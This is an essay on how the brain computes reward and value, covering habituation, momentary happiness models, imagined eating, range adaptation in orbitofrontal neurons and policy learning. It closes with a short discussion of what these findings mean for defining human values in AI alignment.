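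Barlassina says he doesn't know why felt valence evolved, since urges such as hunger can direct behaviour without feeling pleasant or unpleasant. Dayan's theory suggests a possible function, teaching an animal about food before digestion is complete. A command to have more of a taste could do this if the brain also learned from it. But Dayan's model requires only a number that rises when something sweet enters the mouth, so it would work equally well if the animal felt nothing.

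## Why does an outcome feel different after many repetitions?

People often enjoy a song more after a few hearings and tire of it after many, although the recording stays the same. Repetition starts several processes at once, and they change different quantities.

The listener learns to predict the song, so the prediction error shrinks, as it did in the juice example. If pleasure depended on the prediction error, the pleasure would fade even though the reward had not.

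The listener may also habituate to the song. *Exploring the effects of habituation and scent in first-person 360-degree videos* gives the example of a ringing phone, which distracts people much less after a while. People who have habituated to a food salivate less, make less effort to get it and eat less of it. The response usually returns after a rest, and a new stimulus can restore it for a time. If reward depends on how strongly the brain responds to the stimulus, habituation reduces the reward itself.

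People also tend to like something more just because they have encountered it before. The psychologist Robert Zajonc named this the *mere-exposure effect* in 1968. Later reviews of the experiments found that liking often levels off or falls after very many exposures.

Finally, an animal may learn what an outcome leads to. A flavour gains value if nutrients follow it and loses value if illness does.

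Each process should leave a different pattern if it acts alone:

| Process | What changes | Does the effect wear off with time? | Does something new undo it? | Does it spread to similar things? | Does it persist in other bodily states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better prediction | The prediction error | Only through forgetting | No, but an unannounced outcome brings back the full error | Yes, if the same cue predicts them | Yes, unless the new state changes the reward |
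| Habituation | The response to the stimulus, and perhaps the reward | Yes | Yes, for a while | Partly | Yes |
| Familiarity | Liking | Slowly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Learning about consequences | The value estimate | No, new experience has to correct it | No | Yes, to things with the same features | Not always, because the estimate may depend on the state |

Better prediction and habituation are easy to confuse because both weaken a response. An experimenter could separate them by giving an animal juice many times after a flash of light, then once without the flash. The response to the juice should immediately return to full strength if the animal had only learned to predict it, but stay weak if the animal had habituated. After a day's rest, with the flash back in place, the response should be weak if the animal had only learned to predict the juice and strong if it had habituated.

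### Happiness and expectations

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, studied how feelings change over a long run of small wins and losses. In a brain scanner, 26 people each made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble. Every two or three choices, they moved a slider to rate their current happiness from 0 to 100. During the session, their money grew from £20 to £28.51 on average. Their happiness started at 60 and ended at 54, a difference that could easily be chance. But one rating typically differed from the next by 17 points, although no prize was larger than £3.

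The researchers explained the ratings with a formula:

happiness = baseline + w₁ × certain rewards + w₂ × expected values of gambles + w₃ × prediction errors

Each of the last three terms adds up past trials, with older trials counting for less. On average, an event's influence fell to 61% of its previous level with each trial, so a pound won five trials ago had 8% of the effect of a pound won just now. All three weights were positive, and prediction errors had more weight than expected values.

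Suppose that w₂ is 4 and w₃ is 6, in points of happiness per pound. Someone who takes an even chance of £2 or nothing expects £1, so winning adds 4 × 1 + 6 × 1, or 10 points. If the chance of winning were 90%, they would expect £1.80, and winning would add 4 × 1.8 + 6 × 0.2, or 8.4 points. The same £2 feels slightly worse when it is more likely. But a good gamble also feels better before its outcome is known. In another experiment with 21 people, Rutledge and colleagues hid the outcomes of about half the gambles, and higher expectations raised happiness even when people never found out whether they had won.

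People may have lost track of their earnings, so the researchers displayed the running total to another 22 people throughout the task. The formula still worked, and the last ten trials accounted for any link between earnings and the final rating. In a shorter smartphone version, with points instead of money, 18,420 people gave more than 200,000 ratings. Again, the score rose while average happiness did not. According to FORRT, an organisation that catalogues replications, Vanhasbroeck and colleagues mostly confirmed the original results in a preregistered replication in 2021.

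Under the formula, people don't adapt completely. If someone received the same certain reward on every trial, the first term would climb for a few trials and then settle at about 2.6 times the effect of a single reward. Happiness would return to its baseline only if expectations came to match the new level of reward. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that this could happen when people keep updating their estimates, and that it might explain why people adapt to lasting changes in their circumstances.

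Activity in the ventral striatum during the choices and outcomes predicted later happiness ratings, and *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* notes that a drug that raises dopamine levels strengthened the effect of prediction errors on happiness. These findings are consistent with happiness being a conscious readout of the dopamine error signal, but a later experiment complicates that interpretation.

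In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had 75 people bet points on races between two cars. The players could see the prize for each car but had to learn from experience which car won more often. The prizes varied at random, so their size didn't help players predict the next race. If a player thinks a car has an 80% chance of winning and it wins, the error in the predicted probability is 1 − 0.8, or 0.2, whatever the prize. The reward prediction error is 0.2 times the prize, which is 2 points for a prize of 10 and 18 for a prize of 90.

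Errors in probability explained happiness clearly better than reward prediction errors did, both when one car was always more reliable and when the more reliable car switched every 20 trials. Players were much happier after wins than after losses, with average ratings of about 64 and 35 in the stable version. But prize size did affect their choices. When the less reliable car was the better bet overall, they picked it 61% of the time in the stable version and 76% in the changing one. The happiness they reported was therefore not what made them want the larger prizes, which makes momentary happiness a poor candidate for the reward signal. It seems closer to a record of whether the player's expectations have just proved too pessimistic or too optimistic.

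### Eating in the imagination

In *Thought for Food*, Morewedge, Huh and Vosgerau (2010) found that people can tire of a food without eating any. In their first experiment, 51 people each imagined 33 actions in a row. A control group imagined putting 33 coins into a laundry machine. A second group imagined inserting 30 coins and then eating 3 M&Ms, and a third imagined inserting 3 coins and then eating 30 M&Ms. Everyone then got a bowl of real M&Ms. The Los Angeles Times' *Imagine each bite, and maybe you’ll eat less* reports that people who had imagined eating 30 ate 47% less than those who had imagined eating 3, and 46% less than those who had imagined eating none. The amounts were small, about 2 grams compared with 4, according to Live Science's *To Eat Less, Imagine Every Bite*.

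The effect was specific to the food, as imagining cheese changed how much cheese people ate but imagining M&Ms did not. It also depended on imagining eating the food. National Geographic's *curb those food cravings by imagining yourself eating lots of food* describes a version in which people pictured moving M&Ms into a bowl. Those who pictured moving 30 then ate more than those who pictured moving 3.

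Three groups of researchers have now compared people who imagined eating 30 sweets with people who imagined none. The effect size is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations:

| Study | People compared | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morewedge and colleagues | 34 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Camerer and colleagues | 89 | 0.76 | 0.0006 |
| Michele and colleagues | 49 | 0.43 | 0.138 |

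The strongest evidence comes from *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, in which Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 21 prominent experiments in 2018. They planned each replication in advance, with comments from most of the original researchers. About 62% of the experiments, including this one, replicated successfully.

Michele, Liptáková and colleagues (2019), in *Imaginace jídla a jeho konzumace*, tested Czech students with Lentilky, a similar sweet, and concluded that the original result might have been chance, but their data don't support such a strong conclusion. The students ate 7.7 grams on average after imagining eating no sweets, 6.8 after imagining 3 and 5.8 after imagining 30, which is the order that habituation predicts. The study had enough students to detect an effect as large as the original, but not one half that size, and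 its results are compatible with anything from no effect to a large one.

*Mental imagery interventions reduce subsequent food intake* (Missbach et al., 2014) also found the effect with gummy bears and walnuts, though it was weaker when people had just used up their self-control on another task. FORRT lists a failed 2026 replication of a related but less direct test. In the replication, people who scored higher on simulating eating did not choose fewer French fries. The basic effect is probably real, but it may be smaller than the first experiment suggested.

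Imagined sweets provide no nutrients, don't fill the stomach and don't stimulate the taste buds, so neither need nor sensation can explain the result. Morewedge and colleagues found that people wanted to eat the food less but did not find it less palatable. This differs from sensory-specific satiety, in which the taste itself becomes less pleasant, and suggests that repetition can reduce wanting without reducing liking.

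Another possible explanation is that imagining eating M&Ms lowers their learned value. Imagined eating brings less pleasure than real eating, so each imagined bite might produce a small negative prediction error. The reward from a real M&M would stay the same, so the first one should taste better than expected and revive people's appetite, whereas if they have habituated, each real M&M should reduce their appetite further. Waiting a day before offering the bowl would also help distinguish the two explanations, because habituation should wear off by then and a lowered learned value should mostly remain.

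### Meeting people in the imagination

Imagination can also make people value something more. In *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to list people they knew, then picked out acquaintances whom each volunteer neither liked nor disliked much. On each of 96 trials, a volunteer in a brain scanner chose between two acquaintances, then spent eight seconds imagining an encounter with the chosen one. The experimenters supplied the scenarios. Pleasant ones, such as receiving birthday wishes, came up 80% of the time for some acquaintances and only 30% for others. The rest were neutral or unpleasant, such as getting a bicycle back broken. The volunteer then rated how pleasant the imagined encounter had been.

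The 49 volunteers included in the analysis came to choose the acquaintances with the better scenarios. After the task, they also reported liking these people more than before, relative to acquaintances who had not appeared in it. Volunteers who developed a stronger preference during the task tended to show a larger rise in liking (a correlation of 0.40).

The learning rule from the juice example explained the choices best. The reward was the rated pleasantness, coded as 1 or 0, and the starting value for each person was 0.5. The rule fitted 32 of the 49 volunteers better than any alternative, including one in which people merely repeat their earlier choices. Activity in the ventral striatum also followed the rule's prediction errors.

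In this experiment, an imagined outcome apparently stood in for reward. The pleasantness came mostly from a scenario the volunteer had not chosen, so it didn't just reflect the value already attached to the person, and it could correct that value as a ground-truth signal would. But the volunteers gained no evidence about the real acquaintances, because the imagined events had not happened. The pleasantness of the scenarios must have come from innate responses or earlier experience. Imagination can therefore move worth from one thing to another, but it isn't an independent source of worth. Dabas and colleagues warn that someone who keeps imagining bad encounters could learn from them as if they had happened, and nothing in the outside world would correct the result.

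The learning rule also predicted that the value of an acquaintance with mostly poor scenarios would fall from 0.5 towards 0.3, but the volunteers liked these people no less than before. The researchers suggest that the scenarios may have been too mild or less vivid, or that repeatedly imagining anyone makes them more likeable, as in mere exposure, which would have cancelled the loss.

Imagining encounters with acquaintances increased liking, while imagining eating M&Ms reduced desire. The most likely reason is that the volunteers who imagined encounters hardly ever repeated one, while those who imagined eating M&Ms pictured the same bite 30 times. Volunteers could learn more about the acquaintances from each new scenario, but they learned nothing new about M&Ms from the repeated bite, and the repetition allowed habituation to build up. If this is right, imagining the same birthday greeting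 30 times in a row should make it less appealing.

### Why people like both the new and the familiar

Dayan also describes a model of aesthetic value, which he developed with Brielmann, that derives both an interest in novelty and a fondness for the familiar from a single quantity.

The model assumes that a sensory system works best when it is well prepared for whatever it will meet. Let q(x) be the probability that the system currently gives to a sight or sound x, and let P(x) be how often the brain expects to meet x in future. The system's fit to its future is the average

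Φ = Σ P(x) log q(x)

Liking is the change in this fit when a person sees or hears something. Seeing a picture makes the system better at processing it, so q changes to q′. It also leads the brain to expect that picture, or others like it, a little more often, so P changes to P′. The total change has two parts:

ΔΦ = Σ P′(x)[log q′(x) − log q(x)] + Σ [P′(x) − P(x)] log q(x)

The first part is the benefit of learning, which is large for something new that the system can learn to process. The second is the benefit of expecting more of something the system already handles well. This second part is positive for pictures that are easier to process than average and negative for harder ones. Some theorists hold that people find things beautiful because they learn from them, and others hold that it is because the things are easy to process. The model includes both ideas.

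A toy version can produce the rise and fall of liking with exposure. Suppose the world contains only two pictures, one ordinary and one strange. The brain expects to see them equally often, but its sensory system gives the strange one a probability of only 0.2. Each time the person looks at the strange picture, the sensory system's probability for it moves 5% of the way to 1, and the brain's expected probability of seeing it moves 10% of the way to 1.

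| Viewing of the strange picture | Benefit of learning | Benefit of ease | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.077 | −0.069 | 0.008 |
| 5th | 0.048 | −0.021 | 0.027 |
| 10th | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.032 |
| 20th | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.023 |
| 50th | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

At first the person can learn a lot from the picture but finds it hard to process, and the two effects on liking nearly cancel. Liking then grows as the picture gets easier to process. Eventually the person has little left to learn and already expects to see the picture almost all the time, so liking fades.

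The toy model can also explain why an old favourite becomes enjoyable again after a break. If the person doesn't see the picture for a year, the brain may go back to expecting it only half the time, while the sensory system still processes it easily. Liking at the next viewing is then about 0.11, more than three times its earlier peak. Recovery after a rest is usually a sign of habituation, but the model produces it without any response weakening.

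*A link between age, affect, and predictions?* reports that people tend to feel good when they successfully predict what they perceive, which gives some independent support for the benefit of ease. But the shape of the curve depends on the two rates of change. If the sensory system moved 12.5% of the way at each viewing instead of 5%, liking would be highest at the first viewing and fall from then on. To test the model, researchers would have to measure how fast people learn to process a picture, perhaps from how quickly they recognise it, and use that to predict the rise and fall of liking. Dayan also says it is unclear how the brain would turn this kind of liking into wanting.

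### Does the reward itself have to change?

The formula for happiness can explain the ratings in the gambling task through changing expectations alone, even if a pound is worth the same on the last trial as on the first. Likewise, a pleasant scenario in the imagined encounters could bring the same reward every time while the estimate for the acquaintance rose to match it.

A changing estimate could explain part of the mere exposure effect, although this effect looks harder to explain because no reward follows the picture. Suppose people are wary of unfamiliar things and start with a value of −1 for a strange picture. Nothing bad happens when they see it, so the reward is 0, the error is +1 and the estimate rises towards 0. This would explain why people come to tolerate strange things, but not why they come to like the picture or why liking falls again after many exposures. Explaining those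 effects requires either a reward that depends on past exposure or a shaping term such as the one in the aesthetic model.

The results for imagined eating leave open whether the reward changes. If people already know what M&Ms are worth, thirty more imagined bites should produce no prediction error and no change in value, so ordinary learning from a fixed reward can't explain why their desire falls. The reward may have changed, or people may temporarily want M&Ms less even though the reward and the stored value are the same. The case for a changing reward is stronger when people actually eat, because the taste itself becomes less pleasant, but this is evidence of a changing reward only if felt pleasure is the reward or follows it closely.

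An experiment could test directly whether repetition changes the reward. Suppose a person eats 30 sweets, and a red light comes on just before each of the first five and a blue light just before each of the last five. If repetition lowers the reward from 1 to 0.4, the red light will acquire a higher value than the blue one, and the person should still prefer it the next day, when their appetite has recovered. If repetition only reduces wanting temporarily, both lights will have been trained by equal rewards, and the person should have no preference by then.

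## Does the brain store absolute values, or only comparisons?

How good something seems depends on what else is available, as well as on bodily need and repetition. A brain that only compared the options in front of it would not need to store how good each one is. This possibility is the best argument for the strong context-only account. Much of the evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reports that numerous studies have confirmed that neurons in this region encode subjective value.

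### Neurons that follow the better option

Hayden and Niv discuss an experiment in which Tremblay and Schultz (1999) recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex while macaques worked for food. The monkeys preferred raisins to apple, and apple to cereal. Each recorded trial offered one food, from a pair that stayed the same throughout a block of trials. When the pair was raisins and apple, one neuron fired before raisins but not before apple. When the pair was apple and cereal, the same neuron fired before apple. Of 65 neurons that distinguished between the foods, 40 responded differently depending on the pair. Nearly all the others responded only to raisins or only to cereal, whatever the other food was. In *Relative reward processing in primate striatum*, Cromwell, Hassani and Schultz found that nearly half of the striatal neurons they studied also changed their response to a reward depending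 on which other rewards were available.

In 2009, Padoa-Schioppa described *range adaptation*, in which neurons that carry the value of an offer respond less to each extra drop of juice when the amounts on offer cover a wider range. Suppose a neuron can add up to 20 spikes per second to its resting rate. If the offers run from 0 to 2 drops, each drop adds 10 spikes per second. If they run from 0 to 10 drops, each drop adds only 2, so an increase of 10 spikes per second could mean one drop or five, depending on the range. *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation* reports signs of the same scaling in brain scans of people choosing between immediate and delayed payments.

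Hayden and Niv think that a signal that depends on the alternatives is better described as a preference than as a value. If the brain chooses by comparing values, it must have a value for each option before the comparison, but a relative signal can exist only after it. Neural recordings made while offers were shown one after the other seem to support them. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) found that many neurons encode the difference between the two values when the second offer appears.

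Some of these neurons may not carry value. In the orbitofrontal cortex, some neurons fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relationship. If an experiment uses only three or four options, neurons that merely identify each option could produce this mixture by chance. In an experiment that Hayden and Niv cite, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2013) measured identity and value separately, and orbitofrontal activity followed identity.

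However, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, found that a neuron's response to one good usually did not depend on what other goods were available at the same time. This is compatible with Tremblay and Schultz's finding. Tremblay and Schultz's monkeys saw one food at a time during the recordings, so the neurons must have adjusted to the foods in the whole block and not to another food on the same trial. A neuron can adjust to a range in this way without comparing options.

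### Learning the wrong favourite

People make mistakes that look like a result of range adaptation. Hayden and Niv describe an experiment in which Palminteri and colleagues (2015) taught people about options in pairs. Both options in one pair sometimes brought a reward, and both options in another sometimes brought a punishment. People also saw what the option they rejected would have brought. When they later chose between the worse option from the rewarding pair and the better option from the punishing pair, they tended to choose the one from the punishing pair. Bavard and colleagues have reported similar errors.

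Range scaling can produce this mistake. Suppose a learner converts each outcome into its position between the worst and best outcomes in its pair:

scaled outcome = (outcome − worst) / (best − worst)

The learner then stores the average scaled outcome for each option.

| Option | What it brings | True average | Stored average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better option, rich pair | £10 on 75% of trials | £7.50 | 0.75 |
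| Worse option, rich pair | £10 on 25% of trials | £2.50 | 0.25 |
| Better option, poor pair | £1 on 75% of trials | £0.75 | 0.75 |
| Worse option, poor pair | £1 on 25% of trials | £0.25 | 0.25 |
| Better option, losing pair | A loss of £1 on 25% of trials | −£0.25 | 0.75 |
| Worse option, losing pair | A loss of £1 on 75% of trials | −£0.75 | 0.25 |

Within each pair, the learner always makes the right choice. But if an experimenter offers it the worse option from the rich pair and the better option from the poor pair, it chooses the one from the poor pair, which pays an average of 75p, over the one from the rich pair, which pays an average of £2.50. It even prefers the better losing option, which can never win anything.

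Such errors are evidence against a fixed scale of value, but they are also hard for the strong context-only account to explain. If people formed a fresh preference from their beliefs about the two options, they could avoid the error just by remembering that one brings gains and the other brings losses. Instead, they seem to carry over a judgement formed in the old pair. A defender of the account could reply that people remember only a belief, such as "this was the good one". An experimenter could test this reply by asking people what each option used to bring and checking whether those who remember correctly still make the mistake.

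### Choosing without a common currency

Hayden and Niv also argue that the brain rarely needs a *common currency*, a single scale for comparing any two things. Someone who is extremely thirsty may prefer an orange to a car, and someone who has to travel may prefer the car, without working out the worth of either. Someone looking for a flat can compare the rents, and consider size only if the rents are similar. A rule of this kind, called the *priority heuristic*, reproduces many of the odd choices between gambles that led economists to develop elaborate theories of value. When experimenters let people choose what information to look at, people tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next, rather than adding up everything about one option first.

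A swarm of honeybees chooses a nest site in a similarly piecemeal way. Sites differ in roughly 20 respects, but each scout checks only three or four, and not very accurately. If a site seems good enough, the scout signals its quality to other bees, and scouts for different sites compete for supporters. The signals correlate weakly with the sites' true quality, although no bee has calculated it. Hayden and Niv suggest that some apparent value signals in the brain may arise in the same way.

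They also doubt that one scale could fit all of a person's choices. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ⁻¹ dollars if this happens on toss n. The chance of that is (1/2)ⁿ, so each possible toss adds 50 cents to the expected winnings:

(1/2)ⁿ × 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 1/2

In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each tails. The number of tosses has no limit, so the expected winnings are infinite, yet people won't pay even $10 to play. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli explained this by proposing that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. But Hayden and Niv point out that, to explain the refusal, the value of each extra dollar would have to fall so fast that the same curve fails to predict other choices.

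These arguments are stronger against a common currency than against evaluation in general. A flat-hunter who compares rents must already prefer to pay less, and must care more about rent than about size. Some process must produce those priorities and revise them after an unhappy year in a small flat, and a reward signal could do that. Hayden and Niv themselves accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to.

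### Policies and habits

Hayden and Niv think that people sometimes learn only a policy, without storing what each action is worth. Li and Daw (2011) had people choose between two options and then showed them the outcomes of both. People's choices, and the prediction errors in their basal ganglia, suggested that they updated the two options in opposite directions, as a learner does when it stores only how much it favours one option over the other. A learner that stored values should update each option according to its own outcome.

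Policy learning can also explain the mistakes in Palminteri's experiment. People had learned to choose the better option in the punishing pair and to avoid the worse option in the rewarding pair.

Testing people with two equally rewarding options could help to distinguish a stored policy from stored values. Suppose both options pay £1 every time, and people always see both outcomes. A value learner should learn to value them equally, while a policy learner may by chance come to choose one and avoid the other. If people later chose one more often than the other when each appeared beside a new option, stored values alone would not explain the difference.

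Habits could form with even less. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) developed a theory of *habits without values*, in which repetition alone strengthens an action. In a simple version, the strength of a habit, H, moves part of the way towards 1 whenever the animal performs the action:

H ← H + α(1 − H)

If habit strength H starts at 0.5 and the learning rate α is 0.1, repeating an action once raises H to 0.55 and repeating it ten times raises H to about 0.83, whether or not the action is rewarded. The action prediction errors that Greenstreet and colleagues found in dopamine signals could produce such habits.

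Repetition could produce Palminteri's result, because people choose the better option in each pair more often and so build a stronger habit of choosing it. An experimenter could test this by having people choose every option equally often during training. If the result then disappeared, habit would be the likely cause.

But the habit rule works without reward only because it strengthens whatever an animal already does, good or bad. Some other process must first select the better action, as reward does in a policy learner.

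### Can goals supply the reward?

Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, question whether the world supplies any reward to learn from. A program that learns to play a video game receives points from the game, but eating an apple provides a taste, and the brain has to determine whether that taste is good. They call this "the reward paradox". Evolution could have solved it for basic needs such as hunger, but they doubt that a fixed inborn response could explain why a hamburger is worth less to a committed vegetarian, or to someone nervous about an exam.

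One proposal extends the set points of homeostatic theory to goals such as financial stability, moral worth and professional status. On this view, reward is how much closer a person moves to their goals.

Suppose someone wants 10 units each of savings and fitness, and has 4 of savings and 9 of fitness. Their straight-line distance from the goal is √(6² + 1²), or about 6.1. One more unit of savings reduces the distance to about 5.1, a reward of about 1, while one more unit of fitness reduces it only to 6, a reward of about 0.1. If they had started with 9 units of savings and 4 of fitness, the rewards would be swapped.

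In one of Juechems's experiments, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. They were paid according to whichever animal they had fewer of, so a zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. Their choices depended on how many animals each offer contained and which animal they were short of. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, tracked how much a choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that converting the animals into money limits what the experiment can show. Someone who only wanted as much money as possible would also have corrected the imbalance.

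Taxi drivers provide better evidence for goals of this kind. Drivers who choose their own hours often seem to go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even when customers are plentiful. To earn the most for their hours, they would work longer on good days and go home early on bad ones.

The theory keeps reward but places it inside the brain. Sutton and Barto already assume that an animal's nervous system computes its own rewards, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. It is harder to say whether a goal can provide a ground-truth signal. Suppose a student decides to become a lawyer because the idea appeals to her. Her progress can correct her estimates of how useful it is to study or to skip a party, but not her estimate that being a lawyer would be good. To correct that, she needs some response to the work itself. Juechems and Summerfield allow for such a response, because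 they accept that liking alone drives some behaviour, such as taking an extra bite of dessert when full.

### Choosing the best or the worst

In most experiments on value, people choose the option they like most, so a brain signal for how much they like an option is hard to tell apart from a signal for how well it fits the task. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated the two by asking people to pick either the best or the worst of four consumer products.

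Suppose someone has rated the products 8, 6, 4 and 2. When the goal is to pick the best, their choice is rated 4 points above the average of the others. When the goal is to pick the worst, it is rated 4 points below. A signal for relative reward should be high in the first case and low in the second, while a signal for fit to the goal should be high in both.

In scans of 30 people, activity in the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how well the products fit the goal. The researchers found no signal for relative reward anywhere in the brain, even with a lenient statistical threshold. Choice speed also depended on the goal. When the products were more attractive overall, people picked the best one faster and the worst one more slowly. The same happened in a follow-up experiment in which people received one of the products.

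The result weakens many earlier claims to have found value in the brain, but goals don't explain all of the activity, despite the paper's title. The same regions were also more active when the four products were more attractive overall, whether people were looking for the best or the worst. People's ratings of how much they liked each set followed the same pattern. Some evaluation apparently stays the same when the goal changes, as the learned-estimate account predicts. It looks like an estimate of how good the products would be. It can't be the reward signal, because the choices in the scanner were hypothetical and nobody received anything. Frömer and colleagues also warn that single neurons may carry signals that brain scans don't detect.

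### Recovering value from a scaled signal

Range adaptation doesn't have to destroy information about absolute value. If a later stage in the brain can take account of the range, it can recover the original amount.

*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) explains what would happen without this correction. Suppose a monkey chooses between up to 2 drops of juice A and up to 5 drops of juice B, and its brain compares only the firing rates of two groups of neurons, one for each juice. One drop of A is half of A's range, so it would match 2.5 drops of B. If the experimenter raised the maximum for B to 10 drops, one drop of A would match 5 drops of B, so A would seem twice as valuable just because larger amounts of B were offered.

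The researchers tested this in 220 sessions with two monkeys by halving or doubling the range of one juice partway through each session. Without any correction, the rate at which the monkeys traded one juice for the other should have changed by a factor of about 2. On average, it changed by a factor of 1.006, which is not statistically different from no change.

The correction could happen in the connections between the value neurons and the neurons that make the decision. When juice B ranges from 0 to 10 drops, 2.5 drops produce a quarter of the maximum response, and a connection that multiplies this by 10 gives 2.5. When the range is 0 to 5, the same amount produces half the maximum response, and multiplying by 5 also gives 2.5.

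Scaling a signal and then reversing the scaling improves precision. If a neuron has 20 spikes to cover a range of 10 drops, a random error of 2 spikes equals one drop. If the same 20 spikes cover only 2 drops, the error equals a fifth of a drop. Rustichini and colleagues proved that range adaptation gives the highest average payoff when firing rises linearly with value, as it roughly does in these neurons.

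The monkeys probably avoided the mistakes that people made in Palminteri's experiment because they were choosing between amounts on offer at that moment, while the people had to rely on what they had learned earlier. If memory keeps the scaled value but not the range used to scale it, no later stage can reverse the scaling. The same mechanism could then help an animal choose well within one setting but mislead it when the options appear in a new combination.

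### Do these values cause choices?

Hayden and Niv worry more broadly that a neuron could follow preferences perfectly without causing them. According to Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) showed with electrical stimulation that offer values in the orbitofrontal cortex help to cause choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) also links the region to the comparison between offers.

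The stimulation result makes it much less likely that these signals are just by-products of choosing. It doesn't establish a common currency, because stimulation could also change a choice by strengthening a preference or drawing attention to one offer. It also doesn't refute the strong context-only account, because changing any evaluation would affect the present choice under that account too. To refute it, researchers would need evidence that the evaluation was retrieved from storage or that a separate reward had trained it.

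### Rewards that people set themselves

Molinaro and Collins (2023) attribute context effects to rewards that people set internally. For example, suppose that winning whatever prize a pair offers feels like success, and that success is rewarding in itself. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0, while money counts as a fraction of £10. The reward is a weighted average of the two, with weight w on success.

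The worse option in the rich pair succeeds a quarter of the time and pays £2.50 on average, so its value is 0.25 whatever the weight. The better option in the poor pair succeeds three quarters of the time and pays 75p on average, so its value is

0.75w + 0.075(1 − w)

This is greater than 0.25 when w is above about 0.26, so giving success just over a quarter of the weight is enough to make people choose the poorer option.

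A middle prize would help distinguish this explanation from range scaling. If the prizes in a set are £0, £5 and £10, range scaling gives the £5 prize a value of 0.5. If only the top prize counts as success, the £5 prize gets no credit for success, so people should undervalue it.

On this view, context changes the reward, and ordinary learning then stores the result as a value. This is compatible with the learned-estimate account. A problem would arise only if the feeling of success came from the same estimate that the feeling was supposed to correct, for example if people felt successful just because they had picked the option they already favoured.

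### Reward, stored value or a fixed scale?

The findings that seem to favour the strong context-only account threaten different parts of the rival theory:

| Finding or argument | Reward | Stored value | Fixed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range adaptation in neurons | No threat | No threat if the brain corrects for the range | Threatened in the neurons, but not necessarily in the choice |
| Mistakes after learning in separate pairs | No threat | Some threat, since a stored policy also explains them | Threatened |
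| Choice by simple rules | No threat | Unnecessary for some choices | Threatened |
| Policy learning | Still necessary | Values of actions threatened | Unnecessary |
| Habits from repetition | Unnecessary once the habit has begun | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Reward as progress towards goals | Threatened only as something the outside world supplies | No threat | Threatened, because worth depends on the goal |
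| Brain activity that follows fit to the goal | No direct threat | Older evidence weakened | Threatened for relative value, but not for overall attractiveness |

The learned-estimate account doesn't need a fixed scale, so evidence against one doesn't refute it. The strong account, which does without reward, requires evidence that outcomes alter later choices only by changing what people believe will happen. That claim is difficult to reconcile with the behavior of Palminteri's participants, who tended to choose an option they had seen bring punishments over one they had seen bring rewards.

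## What does the answer change for theories of human values and for AI alignment?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their designers intend. Some alignment researchers hope to give AI human values, or to have it acquire values the way people do, so they need to know what "human values" refers to in the brain. If valence is a learned estimate trained by a separate reward, the phrase could refer to the innate reward function, the learned value function, or neither.

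Addictive drugs show why the choice matters. In *Reward function design* (2025), Byrnes points out that a highly addictive drug would bring a large reward, yet many people refuse to try it because they don't want to become addicted. Their learned values determine what they do, not the reward the drug would bring. Some people even change their own rewards to match their values, as when someone with an opioid addiction takes naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects. It is natural to say that such people are acting on their values, and that the pull of the drug is not one of those values. But learned values can be out of date, as when Dickinson went looking for watermelon and gagged on it.

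### Reward as evidence

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, proposed in 2024 that human values are neither of these things. They start from everyday remarks, such as when someone says that they thought they wanted something until they tried it, or that a goal they had pursued for years was never really their own. These remarks express beliefs about values, and beliefs can be wrong. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that people have something like a map of their own values, which they revise as evidence comes in.

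Facts about how the world is don't show how it ought to be, so it isn't obvious where evidence about values could come from. They propose that it comes from reward. For example, a pleasant taste or a feeling of disgust is evidence about what a person values, and the person weighs it together with everything else they know.

Their example is escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. Someone eats it without knowing what it is, enjoys it and concludes that it is good. When the person finds out about the larvae, they feel disgusted and lower their opinion of the dish. Then they hear that it is healthy and raise their opinion again, without any new reward, because they already believe that health is valuable. Finally, they reflect that any insect in their mouth would disgust them, so the disgust is weak evidence about their values, and they partly disregard it.

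Statisticians call this last step *explaining away*. Suppose the person starts with a 20% chance that eating larvae conflicts with their values, and an independent 50% chance that they have an automatic aversion to insects. Either would certainly cause disgust, and nothing else would. The chance of disgust is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, so feeling it raises the chance of a conflict to 0.2/0.6, or about 33%. If the person then becomes certain that they have the aversion, the chance of a conflict falls back to 20%, because they would have felt disgust with or without a conflict.

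Like the learned-estimate account, the proposal keeps reward separate from a learned estimate, but it says that people estimate their values instead of future reward. Under the standard learning rule, an error of a given size changes the estimate by the same amount whatever caused it. Wentworth and Lorell's proposal predicts that two people who feel equally disgusted will change their evaluations by different amounts if only one of them attributes the disgust to a reflex. An experimenter would need to measure what they eat as well as what they say, since a person might decide that escamoles are fine and still not want any.

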